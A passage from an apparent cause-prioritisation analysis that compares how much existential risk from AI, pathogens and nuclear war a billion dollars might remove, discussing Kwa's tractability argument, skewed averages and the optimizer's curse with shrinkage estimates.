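| Nuclear food pilots, with the resilient-foods survey | 68 | 25 | 37% |

The last two rows use the same estimate of the share. They differ because the global catastrophe researchers surveyed put the expected loss from a full-scale war at about 500 bp over 20 years, far above the superforecasters' 7.4 bp for the century. That survey had only eight respondents, Buhl's estimate was quick, and the 2024 survey of policies to prevent a war measures deaths instead of existential risk. The nuclear rows therefore deserve little weight, and one more careful estimate could easily reverse them.

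### Which differs more between causes

Hazem's rule implies that a billion dollars removes 2.1% of AI risk. The worldwide protection plan implies that the same amount removes 0.4% to 1.7% of pathogen risk, and the rough calculation for prevention gives 0.15% of nuclear risk. If these figures are right, the largest share is 14 times the smallest. The table combines these shares with three sets of risk estimates.

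| Risk estimates | AI, bp per billion | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons | Largest risk divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 21 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 0.015 | 100 |
| Experts in each field | 6.3 | 0.4 to 1.7 | 0.08 | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters | 0.8 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 32 |

The causes differ more in risk than in the share of that risk a billion dollars would remove if we use Ord's or the superforecasters' estimates, but the reverse is true if we use the experts' estimates. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives one writer's personal estimates of the risk, which differ even more than Ord's: 50% for AI, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.3% for nuclear war.

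AI ranks first in all three rows, although the superforecasters' estimate of its risk is 26 times lower than Ord's. Disagreement about risk affects the ranking less than the levels because people who are pessimistic about one risk tend to be pessimistic about the others. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the tournament's forecasts as highly correlated across topics. The participants also agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the follow-up survey, where they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had spent nothing on any of these risks.

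Which catastrophes a funder counts can matter as much as whose forecast it uses. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* calculates the value to the American government of removing 1% of each risk by 2100, using the superforecasters' medians, $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate. For extinction, the values are $10.5 billion for AI, $2 billion for nuclear weapons and $0.3 billion for pathogens. For disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity, they are $5.9 billion, $11 billion and $5 billion. The highest value is 35 times the lowest for extinction, where AI ranks first, but only about twice the lowest for these disasters, where nuclear weapons rank first.

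All of this assumes the shares are about right. A 1,000-fold difference in share, like the one between the nuclear and AI funds in the Cross-Cause Fund's example, would outweigh any of the differences in risk.

### Kwa's argument that tractability varies less than 100-fold

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) gives a reason to doubt such large differences. Kwa imagines someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that the smaller one might be 100 times more tractable. The risk from AI would be roughly 300 times the risk from nuclear war if the two were 30% and 0.1%.

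Kwa defines tractability as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. The share that the next billion dollars removes also depends on how much has already been spent. His argument has three steps:

1. Take 10% per doubling as a normal level of tractability.
2. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, before anyone could expect to solve 10% of it. Most problems that can be solved at all should do better than that.
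3. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost completely solved by one doubling. Such opportunities are rare among large, neglected problems.

Most problems therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling. The argument assumes logarithmic returns.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* supplies a model in which this holds even for a problem that pays off only when somebody solves it completely. Suppose the effort required is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. If current effort lies between those limits, raising it from z₀ to z₁ increases the chance of a solution by:

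log(z₁ ÷ z₀) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

If AI safety might need anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion, going from $3 billion to $4 billion raises the chance of success by 4.2 percentage points. If the range spans a factor of a million instead of a thousand, the gain is 2.1 points. Kwa's 10% per doubling corresponds to a required effort that spans ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. To get 1% per doubling from uncertainty about difficulty alone, the range would have to span 100 doublings, a factor of about 10^30, which is absurd. This is good support for his lower limit, as long as the problem is solvable and current spending is within the range.

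Both conditions can fail. A commenter who called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" argued that increasing spending on Covid vaccines from $1 million to $2 million couldn't have supplied the world, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Kwa himself excludes problems that may be impossible, that nobody knows how to attack, or that have linear returns, such as clearing a pile of rubbish. AI alignment might be a problem that nobody knows how to attack, in which case its tractability could be far below 1%.

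The argument is also weak for very neglected fields. One commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat and couldn't find any organisation to fund, so doubling the budget would have achieved nothing. Another suggested that problems look similarly tractable because people define them to be mostly unsolved but still manageable. People don't usually describe undernourishment as 90% solved, although fewer than one person in ten is undernourished. Redefining a problem changes its apparent size and tractability in opposite directions, so the value of a dollar stays the same.

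The most serious objection for existential risk is that work meant to reduce the risk can raise it. If doubling AI governance work is almost as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the expected effect could be close to zero, and no limit on the ratio between two causes' expected effects would hold.

Still, Kwa's range is a useful check on the 1,000-fold ratio in the Cross-Cause Fund's example. If donors have spent a tenth as much on nuclear work as on AI safety, and the next dollar therefore goes ten times as far there, the ratio would require the full 100-fold difference in tractability. Doubling nuclear spending would have to eliminate nearly all nuclear risk, while doubling AI safety spending removed 1% of AI risk. Governments already spend billions of dollars a year on nuclear work, so this is hard to believe unless AI safety work does a great deal of harm.

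### Averages depend on their tails

A funder who maximises expected value needs the average effect of a grant, and with ranges this wide the average can be far above the median. If an estimate has a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is 1.3 times the median when the 90% interval spans a factor of 10, 7 times when it spans a factor of 700, and 12 times when it spans a factor of 1,600. In the last case, the most favourable 5% of possibilities account for 73% of the average.

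A wide distribution can include impossible cases, in which a billion dollars removes more than 100% of the risk. If the median share of risk removed per billion dollars is 2%, with a 90% interval that spans a factor of 700, the average is 14.5%, but half of that average comes from impossible cases. Capping the share at 100% lowers the average to 9.6%. Without the cap, a modeller overstates the value of the work by half, and the error doesn't show in the published median and interval, which are the same either way.

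Averages across people are just as sensitive. In Grilo's analysis, the tournament's mean forecast for AI extinction was 0.12% a year, the median was 0.013% and the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, was 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean, largely because of a few very worried forecasters. A funder who uses the mean should know that they are trusting those forecasters as much as everyone else, which may be right.

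### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Funders compare many estimates and act on the highest ones. Suppose ten projects would each remove 5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, and an analyst's estimate for each is typically within a factor of ten of the truth. The highest of the ten estimates will usually be around 40 basis points. Even if the analyst isn't biased about any single project, choosing the highest estimate selects the one with the largest upward error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the number of projects grows and as the estimates become less certain, so it should be severe for existential risk.

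The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would expect of a typical project before seeing the estimate. On a logarithmic scale the formula is:

shrunk estimate = prior × (estimate ÷ prior)^w

w = P² ÷ (P² + E²)

Here P is the logarithm of the range of the prior, and E is the logarithm of the range of the estimate's error. As the error range widens, w falls from near 1 to near 0, and the adjusted estimate moves from close to the original estimate to close to the prior.

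This example applies a prior of 2 bp per billion, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 20, to two results from the 2022 resilient-foods paper. The survey version's interval for foods, 20 to 20,000 bp per billion, has a geometric midpoint of about 630 and spans a factor of 1,000. Its w is 2² ÷ (2² + 3²), or 0.31, so the shrunk estimate is 2 × 315^0.31, or about 12 bp. The table adds an invented respirator project with a lower but much more precise estimate.

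| Project | 90% interval, bp per billion | Midpoint | w | Shrunk midpoint | Average after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, survey version | 20 to 20,000 | 630 | 0.31 | 12 | 23 |
| Respirator project, invented | 13 to 126 | 40 | 0.80 | 22 | 27 |
| AI safety after $3 billion | 0.2 to 100 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 2.7 | 5 |

Shrinking the estimates makes foods look between four and five times as good as AI safety, down from 140 times. It also moves the respirator project ahead of foods, even though the project's original estimate was 16 times lower.

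The prior is also a judgment, because no charity has a measured record of preventing extinctions. A sceptic who starts from Open Philanthropy's floor of 0.05 bp, with the same hundredfold range, gets shrunk midpoints of about 0.9 bp for foods, 10 bp for respirators and 0.25 bp for AI safety. The order stays the same, but the estimate for foods falls by over 90% and the one for respirators by about half. A donor might also defend a higher prior for foods than for AI safety, since the estimate for foods covers the first $100 million in a new field.

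Shrinking corrects for random errors in separate estimates, but not for an error they all share. If every model of AI safety assumes that doubling the field removes about 10% of the risk, and the true figure is 0.1%, their estimates will be similar and a prior built from them will also be wrong.
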